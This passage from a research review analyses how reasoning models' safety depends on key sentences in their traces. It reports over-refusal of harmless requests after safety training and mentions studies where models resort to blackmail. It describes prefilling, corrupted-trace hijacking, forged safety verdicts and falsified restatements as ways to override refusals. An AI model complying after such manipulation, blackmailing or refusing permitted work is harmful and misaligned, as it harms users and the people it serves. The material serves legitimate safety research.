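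They then selected 32 prompts for which the outcome depended heavily on the trace, and regenerated the reasoning ten times from successive points within it. For the 8B distilled model, most of the variation in outcome disappeared within the first few sentences, often after the first. For GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually. The researchers also wrote the opening sentence of the reasoning themselves, using two restatements of one harmful request that had nearly the same meaning. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), the 8B model's answers averaged 0.98 after one and 0.00 after the other. A 7B model distilled from the same teacher responded in much the same way.

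These opening sentences are part of the query-understanding stage, so in these cases the outcome shifted before the key sentence. The researchers also changed the outcome by inserting the opening sentences, which is causal evidence that a probe result cannot provide. However, Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose prompts on which the trace mattered, and the experiment does not show how common such prompts are. The same model may have a predictable outcome on some requests and an outcome that depends on one sentence on borderline ones.

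### Changes of stance later in the trace

A trace may also turn towards refusal or compliance after its opening. To test whether such turns matter, Ri and colleagues collected four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces, depending on the model, switched at least once between the two leanings. The researchers sampled 100 final answers from the point just before the new stance and another 100 from the point where it ended, and calculated

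Δ = s × (q_after − q_before),

where q is the share of refusals, and s is +1 for a switch towards refusal and −1 for a switch towards compliance. If the trace turns towards refusal and the refusal rate rises from 40% to 70%, Δ is 0.30.

Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Roughly three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, so the answer had effectively settled before the text changed direction. Among the switches that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

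A non-significant result does not prove that a switch had no effect. With 100 answers on each side, a change in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would normally not be statistically significant. The labels are also uncertain, because all three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of the sentences in a check. But the many switches that occurred with the outcome already locked are harder to dismiss. They suggest that a sentence can look exactly like a pivot without changing the answer, at least in models not specially trained for late recovery. Ri and colleagues did not test Reasoning-to-Defend or Safe Trigger, which provide that training.

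### The drop in refusal signal at the first token

Yang and colleagues, who developed SafeToken, studied the same early position but also intervened there. They compared distilled R1 models with instruction-tuned counterparts, which come from the same model families and answer without a trace. First, they identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed to the counterparts' refusals. From the effects of disabling those heads, they derived a refusal direction v_l for each layer l. With h_l,t for the hidden state in layer l at token t, and L for the number of layers, the refusal signal is

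S_t = (1/L) × Σ_l h_l,t · v_l.

A larger S_t means the hidden states point more strongly in the refusal direction. While a reasoning model read a harmful prompt, its S_t stayed fairly close to its counterpart's. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's S_t fell sharply while its counterpart's remained high. Yang and colleagues call this drop onset refusal collapse.

The researchers measured the drop by how much the gap between the two models in each pair widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one, relative to the average size of the signals. On 100 harmful prompts per pair, the gap widened by 189% for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B model and 20% for the 7B model. The size of the drop is a poor guide to how unsafe a model is, because the 7B model had the smallest drop but complied with more StrongReject requests than the 8B model. The 8B model's signal also fell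 on harmless requests, so a drop does not by itself indicate a harmful response.

The interventions provide better evidence that the state at the first token matters. Forcing a single safety-related word there sharply reduced attack success, as described earlier. Adding the refusal direction to the hidden states at that token, without changing the text, had a similar effect. It lowered attack success on StrongReject from 37.4% to 7.4% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 15.0% for the 7B model. SafeToken's trained embedding prevents the initial drop in the refusal signal, which then stays higher through the rest of the trace.

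SafeToken's weakness against jailbreak prompts extends to GCG, an automated search for text that triggers compliance. With the 8B model, SafeToken reduced GCG's success rate from 62.0% to 25.3%, whereas STAR-1, which fine-tunes the whole model, reduced it to 3.8%. Yang and colleagues connect this weakness to the drop at the first token. SafeToken helps when a model detects the danger but does not refuse, so it helps little if the prompt has already interfered with detection. If this is right, a strong intervention at the first token cannot replace training on how the model interprets the request.

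### Why ordinary first words predict so little

The two sets of results seem to conflict. The first word of the trace barely predicted the outcome in Ri and colleagues' control test, but changing that word prevented most of the harmful answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

The likely explanation is that ordinary first words hardly vary. Yang and colleagues found that the vast majority of traces, including those that ended in refusal, began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright". At the model's last layer, these two words had nearly all of the probability. Suppose 100 traces all begin with "Okay" and 37 of them lead to harmful answers. The first word can't help predict which 37, but it still has a large effect on the outcome if replacing it with "Safety" reduces the number to 4 or 5. Prediction depends on natural variation in the first word, and the model almost never produces the forced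 word by itself.

The reasoning models seem to start with "Okay" because of the instruction to produce something. In Yang and colleagues' attribution analysis, words such as "write" and "tutorial" influenced these models' opening more than three times as much as the most influential harmful word did. For their instruction-tuned counterparts, the ratio was about two.

The contrast could also be partly due to the experiments using different models. However, in a supplementary analysis of the 8B distilled R1 model, Ri and colleagues found the same clear separation between refusals and compliances in the hidden states at the first token. Both findings can therefore hold for the same model, since its hidden state may already favour one outcome while new text may still push it towards the other.

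Experiments further into the trace also show that models tend not to write what would change their course. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeThink, a method that scores each reasoning step for safety and inserts "Wait, think safely" when the score is too low. The experiments used models that process both images and text. On one model and benchmark, attack success fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. Limiting insertions to the first three steps or fewer was usually enough. Under attack, the models rarely produced a safe step without an insertion, and even the best of 20 sampled steps stayed below the safety threshold.

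The improvement depended on the content of the inserted text, not merely on interrupting the reasoning, since "Wait, think again" did not redirect it. Mentioning safety can also push a model towards refusing harmless requests. When Ri and colleagues inserted SAFEPATH's primer without training, attack success on Olmo-3-7B-Think fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. The primer caused refusals in this model without making it much better at deciding which requests to refuse.

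Forced text does not always have such large effects. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences intended to discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces changed the outcome only slightly. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model generated from its own preceding reasoning had a much larger effect, and in some cases the behaviour disappeared.

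Macar and colleagues observed that models often ignored or soon contradicted insertions that did not fit the surrounding text. An experiment that inserts foreign text could therefore underestimate how much a key sentence contributes when the model writes it itself. That experiment is still the relevant one for an attacker who overwrites the pivot, because the attacker also inserts text the model did not write. An insertion at the start of a trace has no earlier reasoning to clash with, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues' single words were so effective.

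Text only partly determines whether a model refuses. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the written trace and the internal activations each supported refusal in one distilled R1 model, so changing only one left the refusal partly intact.

### SafeKey on four other base models

The effect of a pivot may also depend on the model's previous training. Ri and colleagues applied SafeKey to the same four models, with its published data and largely unchanged settings. They also applied STAR-1's fine-tuning recipe, which lacks SafeKey's two additional objectives. Attack success here is the average share of classifier votes for compliance on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, a set of expert-written prompts about national security and public safety. Over-refusal is the corresponding share of votes for refusal on 2,885 harmless prompts.

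| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, STAR-1 | Attack success, SafeKey | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, STAR-1 | Over-refusal, SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 41.0% | 56.3% | 6.0% | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 35.8% | 52.7% | 38.5% | 45.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 14.8% | 19.4% |

On Olmo-3-7B-Think, over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 36.9% with SafeKey and to 49.8% with STAR-1. None of the four models improved on both attack success and over-refusal with SafeKey. Qwen3-8B became safer against attacks but refused many more harmless requests. Phi-4-Reasoning became slightly less safe against attacks but refused slightly fewer harmless requests. Attack success on GPT-OSS-20B almost tripled.

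The shared training data are a more likely cause of the GPT-OSS-20B result than the pivot objectives, because STAR-1 caused nearly the same increase without those objectives. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies in its trace, and fine-tuning on traces from another source may have displaced that behaviour. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safety traces that the model itself generated, lowered attack success on GPT-OSS-20B to 18.8%, although over-refusal rose to 52.3%. The distilled R1 models in SafeKey's original experiments had no documented safety training, so fine-tuning had less safety behaviour to displace.

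The comparison with STAR-1 also cannot isolate the effect of SafeKey's pivot objectives, because SafeKey's data include 915 harmless requests that STAR-1's lack, and SafeKey trained for twice as many epochs. Zhou and colleagues held the data constant when they measured what the two objectives added, so their comparison isolates that effect better. The retest is stronger evidence about whether the complete recipe transfers to other models, and it did not transfer reliably to these four.

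The two evaluations also scored attacks differently, which makes their absolute rates hard to compare. Ri and colleagues used classifiers to detect refusals, so a vague or harmless answer to a harmful request could count as a successful attack. SafeKey's original evaluation counted only answers with the highest harm score. This difference cannot easily explain the rise on GPT-OSS-20B, because Ri and colleagues used the same classifiers before and after training. The four models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and Ri and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently.

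Training with STAR-1 and SafeKey also made the first token less predictive of the outcome, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. Methods that trained models on their own traces largely preserved the AUROC. After STAR-1 and SafeKey, the traces also contained fewer changes of stance, but the number that significantly affected the answer stayed about the same.

The weaker probe result may mean that SafeKey moves some of the decision from the prompt into the trace, where its key sentence is supposed to act. It could also mean that the same information became harder for a linear classifier to read. The result is compatible with the success of SafeKey's safety heads, because they predict whether the request is safe rather than whether the model will refuse, and they use the whole restatement as well as the request. If the decision did move towards the key sentence, the model would depend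 more on writing that sentence itself, and an attacker who wrote it instead would have a weaker existing tendency to refuse to overcome.

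## Prefilling before the pivot and past it

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in an ordinary test and still comply once an attacker writes its pivot. A short formula shows how. Let p be the probability that the model writes a safe pivot after a harmful request, s the refusal rate after a safe pivot, and u the refusal rate after an unsafe one. Then

refusal rate = p·s + (1 − p)·u.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses harmful requests with probability s = 0.98 after a safe pivot and u = 0.10 after an unsafe one. Before pivot training, it produces a safe pivot with probability p = 0.60, so its overall refusal rate is 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.628. If training raises p to 0.95 and changes nothing else, the refusal rate rises to 0.936. But if an attacker prefills an unsafe pivot, the refusal rate is u, which is 0.10 both before and after training.

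A prefill that stops before the pivot does less damage because it changes p instead of removing it. If the prefill lowers p from 0.95 to 0.80, the trained model's refusal rate is still 0.804. A slightly longer prefill would lower that rate to 0.10, so a developer who tested only the shorter one could wrongly call the model fairly robust.

Tests without prefilling are a poor measure of u, because a model with a high p rarely writes an unsafe pivot. Suppose another training method also reaches p = 0.95 but raises u from 0.10 to 0.70. Without an attack, its model refuses 96.6% of requests instead of 93.6%, a difference that a benchmark of a few hundred requests could easily miss. When an attacker supplies an unsafe pivot, it refuses 70% instead of 10%.

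### Does training change u?

The pessimistic conclusion depends on u staying low during training. That is plausible for methods that train only on safe traces, since they never train the model to recover from an unsafe pivot.

But a model uses the same weights in every context, so training in one context can change its behaviour in others. The text after the pivot also depends on the request and the restatement, which an attacker may leave in place. SafeKey's safety heads strengthen the safety signal in the hidden states for those earlier passages. The model can still use these states after an attacker writes the key sentence, and they might help it recover. Training could also lower u, for example if the model learns to make its whole safety judgement at the pivot and stops examining the request afterwards.

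The value of u may depend on whether the model or an attacker wrote the unsafe pivot. A model that writes its own unsafe pivot is usually responding to a request it was already inclined to answer. An attacker can force an unsafe pivot on any request, including one the model would almost certainly have refused. The refusal rate after a forced pivot, P(refusal | do(K = unsafe sentence)), may therefore be higher than the rate after a natural one, P(refusal | K is unsafe). But the attacker also chooses the wording and can keep writing after the pivot, which may lower the rate. Only an experiment can show which effect is larger for a particular model.

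### SafeKey with 20 prefilled tokens

Zhou and colleagues included a prefilling test among SafeKey's six safety tests. They collected harmful responses that the original 8B distilled R1 model had given to prompts from StrongReject and JBB-Behaviors, two benchmarks of harmful requests, and made the tested models continue from the first 20 tokens of each response. The test has 121 items. The table shows the harmfulness rate, with a 95% interval for the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and SafeKey. The intervals are calculated from the published rates and treat the two models' results as independent samples.

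| Model size | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeKey | Reduction from fine-tuned to SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 66.1% | 29.8% | 16.5% | 13.2 points (2.7 to 23.7) |
| 8B | 70.2% | 24.0% | 12.4% | 11.6 points (2.0 to 21.2) |
| 14B | 48.8% | 18.2% | 7.4% | 10.7 points (2.4 to 19.1) |

All three intervals exclude zero, so SafeKey probably helps against this prefill, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. Because every model was tested on the same 121 items, an item-by-item comparison would probably narrow the intervals, but the three model sizes are not three independent experiments.

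The prefill also removed some of the protection the models had without it. The 8B and 14B SafeKey models gave no responses with the top harm score to the 413 plain requests in the two source benchmarks. With 20 tokens prefilled, they gave 15 and 9 such responses to the 121 items. For the 7B model, the count rose from 2 in 413 to 20 in 121.

These counts leave out less severe failures. The 7B SafeKey model's harm scores averaged 2.43 on the scale from 1 to 5 across the 121 items, and about 1.9 without the 20 responses that scored 5. Since a clear refusal scores 1, a fair number of the remaining responses must not have been clear refusals. A response scores 4 if it contains explicitly prohibited content but does not fully do what the user wanted. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with their own judgements, the most common disagreement was over traces that disclosed unsafe information.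 GPT-4o sometimes gave these a 4 because the response also contained a disclaimer.

### Where the 20 tokens end

The test is informative about u only if the prefill covers the key sentence. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often it does, but five other traces in their paper allow a rough estimate. Two are the openings of responses by fine-tuned 8B models, and three are examples from the instructions given to GPT-4o for locating the end of the query understanding. The restatements in these traces are 14, 25, 34, 44 and 58 words long. A token covers at most one word, and punctuation also uses tokens, so a 20-token prefill would end inside the restatement in four of the five traces. In the trace with the shortest restatement, it would extend a few tokens into the key sentence.

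The estimate is uncertain because none of the five traces comes from the model that supplied the prefills. Two of them also respond to a long jailbreak story, whereas the prefills respond to plain requests, which a model might restate more briefly. Still, most of the prefills probably stopped before the end of the key sentence.

The original 8B model's result is consistent with this. The model had written all 121 openings itself, in responses that turned out harmful. When it continued from these openings again, 70.2% of its responses received the highest harmfulness score. The rate would probably have been closer to 100% if the openings had already contained a decisive unsafe pivot. Some of the shortfall could have another cause, such as a looser standard of harm when the researchers collected the original responses.

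If the prefills did stop early, the test mainly measured p after an attacker's opening, and its results give little information about u. As a rough calculation, if every response below the top harm score counts as a refusal and the invented values s = 0.98 and u = 0.10 are kept, the fine-tuned 8B model's refusal rate of 0.760 implies p = 0.75, and SafeKey's rate of 0.876 implies p = 0.88. But the same improvement would result if p had stayed at 0.75 and u had risen from 0.10 to 0.56. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to label each prefilled response by whether its key sentence was safe, as they did for 60 responses without a prefill.

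### Which part of SafeKey helped

Zhou and colleagues also ran the prefilling test with each of SafeKey's two objectives alone. Converted from percentages, the numbers of harmful responses out of 121 were:

| Model size | Fine-tuned | With query-mask modelling | With safety heads | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| 8B | 29 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 14B | 22 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

In the 7B and 8B models, the safety heads account for nearly all of the gain. Query-mask modelling prevented one harmful response at 7B and added one at 8B, changes too small to distinguish from noise. It helped the 14B model when used alone, but added nothing when combined with the safety heads.

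This is consistent with a prefill that ends before the pivot. A 20-token prefill doesn't change the request and usually lets the model finish the restatement, so the model can still use most of what the heads improved when it writes the pivot.

Whether the model would also use that information after an unsafe pivot is a separate matter. Zhou and colleagues looked at how strongly the key sentence draws on the restatement, using 20 requests from StrongReject and 20 from WildJailbreak. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. With a_ij for the weight from token i to token j in the last layer, averaged over attention heads, their score is

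A_KU = (1/|K|) × Σ_{i in K} Σ_{j in U} a_ij,

where |K| is the number of tokens in the key sentence. SafeKey had a higher score than ordinary fine-tuning, while attention from the key sentence to the request stayed about the same. The measurement covers only the tokens of the key sentence. The sentences after it may draw more on the restatement too, but the experiment did not examine them.

### Divergence along harmful responses

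Another of Zhou and colleagues' analyses is more awkward for the assumption that u stays fixed. They took harmful responses that the original models had written and compared, at each position, the next-token probabilities of the original and trained models. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. With P_new for the trained model and P_old for the original, a common form is

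D_t = Σ_v P_new(v | x, y_<t) × log [P_new(v | x, y_<t) / P_old(v | x, y_<t)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and y_<t is the harmful response up to position t. On average, SafeKey diverged further from the original model than ordinary fine-tuning did at every position up to the 50th token.

Some of these harmful responses had probably passed an unsafe key sentence by then. The divergence at those positions concerns what the model would write after an unsafe turn that it did not write itself, which is the situation u describes. SafeKey therefore seems to have changed the model's behaviour there too, and more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

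However, the divergence does not show which tokens became more likely. Suppose the original model gives "First" a probability of 0.90 and "Next" and "Wait" 0.05 each. If training moves 0.40 from "First" to either "Next" or "Wait", the divergence is 0.69, although only "Wait" is likely to begin a recovery. A high average can also come from large changes in a few responses. Zhou and colleagues interpret the result as a stronger departure from the unsafe path, which is plausible given SafeKey's lower harmfulness rates. But they did not let the models continue from these later positions and count the refusals.

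### SAFEPATH with its opening overwritten

SAFEPATH's pivot is at the very start of the trace, so any prefill there replaces it. Jeung and colleagues tested this with the same short, compliant sentence for every request. The other four attacks in their evaluation were DAN (jailbreak prompts from online communities), PAIR, Jailbreak Trigger (another set of jailbreak prompts), and requests in other languages. The table gives attack success rates and the relative reduction from the original model.

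| Attack | 7B, original | 7B, SAFEPATH | Reduction | 8B, original | 8B, SAFEPATH | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 79.0% | 8.3% | 89% | 82.7% | 5.7% | 93% |
| PAIR | 66.3% | 27.5% | 59% | 95.0% | 26.3% | 72% |
| Jailbreak Trigger | 45.0% | 3.0% | 93% | 50.8% | 2.0% | 96% |
| Multilingual | 9.0% | 4.7% | 48% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 93% |
| Prefilling | 26.2% | 18.6% | 29% | 18.1% | 8.6% | 52% |

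The relative gain is smallest for prefilling at both model sizes, as the formula would predict for an attack that removes the trained pivot. But the attack was weak. The original 7B model's harmfulness score on plain StrongReject requests (49.2) was higher than its attack success rate with the prefill. The two figures may come from different requests and scoring methods, but they are not evidence that the prefill made the model much more compliant.

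It is more surprising that SAFEPATH helped at all. The prefill occupied the only position that training on harmful requests had targeted, yet attack success on the 8B model still fell by 9.5 points. Training that targeted only the pivot therefore seems to have changed how the model behaves even when the pivot is prefilled. This may be because the primer tends to reappear later in the trace. Jeung and colleagues did not count how often it reappeared in the prefilled traces, which would have tested this explanation.

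The weak prefill also limits the result. A generic opening contains nothing specific to the request, so the model can still restate the request, identify the danger and refuse. If an attacker prefills a restatement followed by an unsafe pivot, the model has less opportunity to do this.

Direct Refusal, a comparison method in Jeung and colleagues' study, trains the model to refuse harmful requests without extended reasoning. It reduced the harmfulness score on StrongReject from 49.2 to 26.0 for the 7B model and from 37.3 to 20.8 for the 8B model, but by contrast raised attack success with the prefill from 26.2% to 32.2% and from 18.1% to 25.7%. SafeChain, which trains on complete safe traces, lowered attack success with the prefill slightly, to 22.9% and 15.9%. These differences are modest, and sampling error might explain some of them. If the increase with Direct Refusal is real, its training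 made the model less able to recover from a harmful opening, even though it made the model's own openings safer.

Prefills can be far more effective than the one in this test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found that prefilled openings multiplied attack success by 3.4 on average across 32 open-weight models. Putting the same kind of text at the end of the user's prompt raised it by only 2.8 to 5.0 points in recent safety-trained models. Struppek and colleagues tried more than 20 prefilling strategies and found that they worked consistently against all the major open-weight models. Some reasoning models partly resisted generic openings, but not openings tailored to them.

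### The snowball effect

If training data contain no recoveries, an obvious remedy is to add some. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group from the developers of Reasoning-to-Defend, begins by analyzing how traces go wrong. It describes a "snowball effect", in which a small deviation in one reasoning step grows over the following steps until the answer is harmful.

The experiment used harmful WildJailbreak prompts to test the original 7B distilled R1 model and a version fine-tuned on STAR-1. Each trace was split into steps at the line breaks, and GPT-4o scored every step from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). The analysis then selected traces whose first steps scored 2 or less but whose final answer Llama Guard 3 judged harmful. In these traces, the early steps often averaged below 1.5 and the last ones often exceeded 4.

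Selecting traces that start safe and end harmful guarantees much of this pattern, because such traces must become more harmful somewhere in between. The analysis does not establish how common they are. A gradual rise in the average also does not show that individual traces deteriorate gradually. If one trace jumped from 1 to 5 after a fifth of its length, another after two fifths and so on, the average would still climb smoothly. A low score at the start may only reflect a neutral restatement of the request, which contains nothing harmful even if the model is about to comply. Ri and colleagues found low continuation variance early in the trace, which suggests that this may happen often.

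Zhu, Wu and colleagues report a similar pattern for over-refusal. In traces that began helpfully but ended by refusing a harmless request, the average helpfulness score often fell from above 4.5 in the early steps to below 2 in the second half. The same selection problem applies, but the traces show that models sometimes start toward a helpful answer and then refuse. That gives developers a reason to train models to recover from over-refusal as well as from harmful compliance.

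### Training on errors and corrections

AdvChain's training data contain deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. For a harmful request, a stronger "teacher" model takes a safe trace and inserts a passage that starts to justify compliance. It then adds a passage that identifies the mistake and returns to a refusal, and the rest of the safe trace follows. In the flatmate example, the trace might begin with the breach of privacy, followed by the excuse that people who live together have few secrets anyway, and then a rejection of that excuse because the flatmate has not agreed.

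For a harmless request, the inserted mistake is an unnecessary safety worry, and the correction is a return to helping the user. The dataset contains 800 examples with harmful requests and 200 with harmless ones, all adapted from STAR-1's data.

The training objective is ordinary fine-tuning on the whole output. Write B for the part of the trace before the mistake, E for the mistake, C for the correction, and R and A for the remaining trace and the answer. The model learns to maximise

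log P(B | X) + log P(E | X, B) + log P(C | X, B, E) + log P(R, A | X, B, E, C).

The third term trains the model to correct itself after an unsafe turn, so it acts on u directly. Neither SAFEPATH nor SafeKey has such a term. However, the second term makes the mistake itself more likely and could lower p. Developers could leave E out of the loss and still train the correction, but AdvChain's objective includes E.

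The results on ordinary tests show little sign of this drawback. On the SafeUnlearning jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for the 7B model was 45.4% before training, 28.1% with STAR-1 and 9.3% with AdvChain. On the plain requests of StrongReject, the rates were 45.1%, 6.0% and 2.0%. With Qwen3-4B, AdvChain did marginally worse than STAR-1 on StrongReject, at 1.0% compared with 0.5%. However, Zhu, Wu and colleagues graded only the final answer, so a harmful passage in the trace would not count. A model that has learned to write such passages before rejecting them might score worse under SafeKey's grading, which covers the trace.

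The 7B model's over-refusal rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 16.8% to 18.0%, while it was 42.0% with STAR-1. Maths and coding scores stayed within about two points of the original models' scores. With the total fixed at 1,000 examples, a larger share of harmful requests lowered attack success, and a larger share of harmless requests lowered over-refusal.

### Continuing from a corrupted trace

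AdvChain's evaluation tests prefilling past the pivot, which SafeKey's does not. Zhu, Wu and colleagues took 150 requests that the original 7B model had refused. A teacher model rewrote each safe trace, inserting a thought that turned the reasoning towards compliance, and the tested model continued from the rewritten text. The researchers call this "CoT hijacking", but it is prefilling because the attacker writes part of the trace. They also call it adaptive, although they derived the prefills from the original 7B model's refusals and did not fit them to each defended model.

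| Training | 7B, attack success | 7B, refusals | Qwen3-4B, attack success | Qwen3-4B, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 72.7% |
| STAR-1 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 12.7% | 82.7% |
| SafeChain | 44.0% | 58.0% | 14.0% | 68.0% |
| UnsafeChain | 60.7% | 45.3% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 14.7% | 84.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| AdvChain | 9.3% | 74.0% | 8.7% | 84.0% |

The first row shows how much a pivot can matter. The original 7B model had refused all 150 requests at least once, but after the inserted thought it gave harmful answers to 112 of them. Some of the refusals might not have recurred on a second attempt, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

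STAR-1 is the most relevant baseline for SafeKey, which trains on the same harmful requests and safe traces. Attack success on the STAR-1 version of the 7B model was 6.0% on StrongReject and 54.7% after the corrupted trace. The formula predicts this gap when p is high and u is much lower. But u also changed with training, as STAR-1 reduced attack success after the corrupted trace by 20 points compared with the original model (95% interval roughly 9 to 31 points). Ordinary training on safe traces therefore carried over to unsafe ones to some extent, even though the data contained no examples of recovery.

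RealSafe-R1 is harder to reconcile with the claim that models must practise recovery. It trained on about 15,000 safe traces, without AdvChain's inserted mistakes, and came close to AdvChain's attack success rate. The 5.3-point difference between them is within sampling error for 150 requests. But RealSafe-R1 also refused 66.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and it may have recovered from the corrupted traces partly because it refuses so readily. AdvChain achieved a similar result with far less data and without the same increase in over-refusal, which is a better argument for its method than attack success alone.

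The advantage over STAR-1 also varies by model. It was 45 points on the 7B model, far beyond sampling error, but only 4 points on Qwen3-4B, which could be chance. The gap on Qwen3-4B was small because the original model already resisted most of the corrupted traces and STAR-1 reduced its failures further.

The comparison favours AdvChain in two ways. In both its training examples and the test, a teacher model had inserted an unsafe turn into an otherwise safe trace, so the test measures recovery from a kind of error AdvChain was trained on. AdvChain also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, while the STAR-1 baseline kept its default settings, with a learning rate that Zhou and colleagues give as 10⁻⁵. The higher rate could change the model more for reasons unrelated to the corrections. The gap on the 7B model is large enough that the corrections probably account for much of it, but a fairer comparison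 would use the same training settings for both datasets.

The refusal figures also need caution, because the refusal and attack success rates for the original 7B model add up to 110%. At least a tenth of its responses therefore counted as both refusals and successful attacks. Zhu, Wu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can appear in a response that still provides harmful information, so attack success is the better guide to u here.

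### How u changes with the length of the prefill

The formula treats u as a single number, but u may depend on how much unsafe text the attacker writes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) presents a method for training models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning, and includes a test at several prefill lengths. The models continued from either the beginnings of their own unsafe traces or the complete traces. The table shows safety scores (higher is better) for the original models, models trained with DAPO (a general reinforcement learning algorithm), and models trained with Self-ReSET. The lengths are presumably in tokens.

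| Model | Training | Length 50 | Length 250 | Length 750 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B distilled R1 | None | 13.7 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 7B distilled R1 | DAPO | 31.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 7B distilled R1 | Self-ReSET | 74.8 | 55.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| 8B distilled R1 | None | 17.9 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| 8B distilled R1 | DAPO | 52.8 | 35.8 | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| 8B distilled R1 | Self-ReSET | 82.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
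| Qwen3-8B | None | 7.5 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 56.6 | 48.1 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-ReSET | 87.7 | 84.9 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

If these scores are percentages of safe responses, the original models' values of u lie between about 0.03 and 0.18, so the 0.10 in the invented example is realistic for models without dedicated safety training. The scores' decimals are consistent with samples of only 106 to 131 traces per model, so differences of a few points mean little.

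Prefill length made little difference to the original models, because they were already unlikely to recover after the shortest prefill, but it mattered much more after training. The 7B model trained with Self-ReSET scored 74.8 with the shortest prefill and 39.7 with a full trace, while the same model trained with DAPO scored no better than the original at length 750. Testing only a short prefill would have overstated how well both methods protect the model. Qwen3-8B trained with Self-ReSET lost fewer than seven points over the whole range, so a decline as large as the 7B model's is not inevitable.

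These results show that training can raise u a great deal, but the methods tested were designed for recovery. Neither comparison includes SafeKey, and there appears to be no published test that prefills a SafeKey model past its key sentence. The closest evidence is the STAR-1 result of 54.7% on the 7B model. SafeKey might do better, since its safety heads strengthen the signal in the request and restatement, and its probabilities diverge further from the original model's along harmful responses. Researchers could make a first measurement with the 121 items from SafeKey's own prefilling test by extending each prefill to the end of the key sentence.

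## False safety conclusions placed in the trace

An ordinary prefill can leave the safety judgement to the model, but a false safety conclusion supplies a counterfeit one.

### Three kinds of counterfeit judgement

A false verdict is a claim that a review found the request acceptable. In the flatmate example, the attacker would add a conclusion that reading the messages is fine. An accurate description of what the user wants may still appear just above it.

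A falsified restatement instead misdescribes the request, for example by adding that the flatmate is travelling and has asked the user to check her messages. The model then writes its own verdict. Its reasoning may be sound, but the verdict is about a request the user did not make.

A forged verdict token imitates a label the model uses to record its safety judgements, such as the "safe" label in Reasoning-to-Defend. A bare label contains no argument that the model could check for errors.

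| Counterfeit | What the model still writes | Methods most directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| False verdict | The reasoning after the verdict, and the answer | SafeKey, if it replaces the key sentence; Safe Trigger, if it imitates the safety block |
| Falsified restatement | The verdict and everything after it | SafeKey, which trains the key sentence to draw on the restatement |
| Forged verdict token | Later steps, their labels and the answer | Reasoning-to-Defend |

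Because SAFEPATH's primer gives no verdict, an attacker could leave it in place and add a false verdict after it, as if the model had already done the check. PreSafe strengthens the safety signal in the request, which a restatement inserted in the trace cannot change. However, PreSafe trains the model to refuse without a trace, and the model cannot do this when the attacker has prefilled one.

In Zhu and colleagues' Reasoning-to-Defend, the model learned to predict each step's safety label from earlier steps whose labels were mostly right, so unsafe steps usually carried a warning. The training data therefore gave it little practice at overruling a "safe" label on an unsafe step. The method's main tests use attacks in the prompt, so they do not measure the effect of a forged label.

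### Could SafeKey increase the weakness?

SafeKey could plausibly make a falsified restatement more effective. A model continues an inserted restatement as if it were its own, and SafeKey increases the key sentence's attention to the restatement, so the model may rely more heavily on a false one.

A toy model makes the condition for this clearer. Suppose that

log-odds of a safe key sentence = a·x + b·u,

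where x is 1 for a harmful request, u is 1 for an accurate restatement and −1 for a falsified one, and a and b are the weights the model gives to each. The table shows the probability of a safe key sentence for three invented pairs of weights.

| Weights | Accurate restatement | Falsified restatement |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 88% | 50% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 95% | 27% |
| a = 2.5, b = 2 | 99% | 62% |

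Strengthening only the restatement's influence helps when the restatement is accurate and hurts when it is false. Strengthening the request's influence by more than the restatement's helps in both cases. The argument therefore depends on whether SafeKey strengthens the restatement's influence more than the request's.

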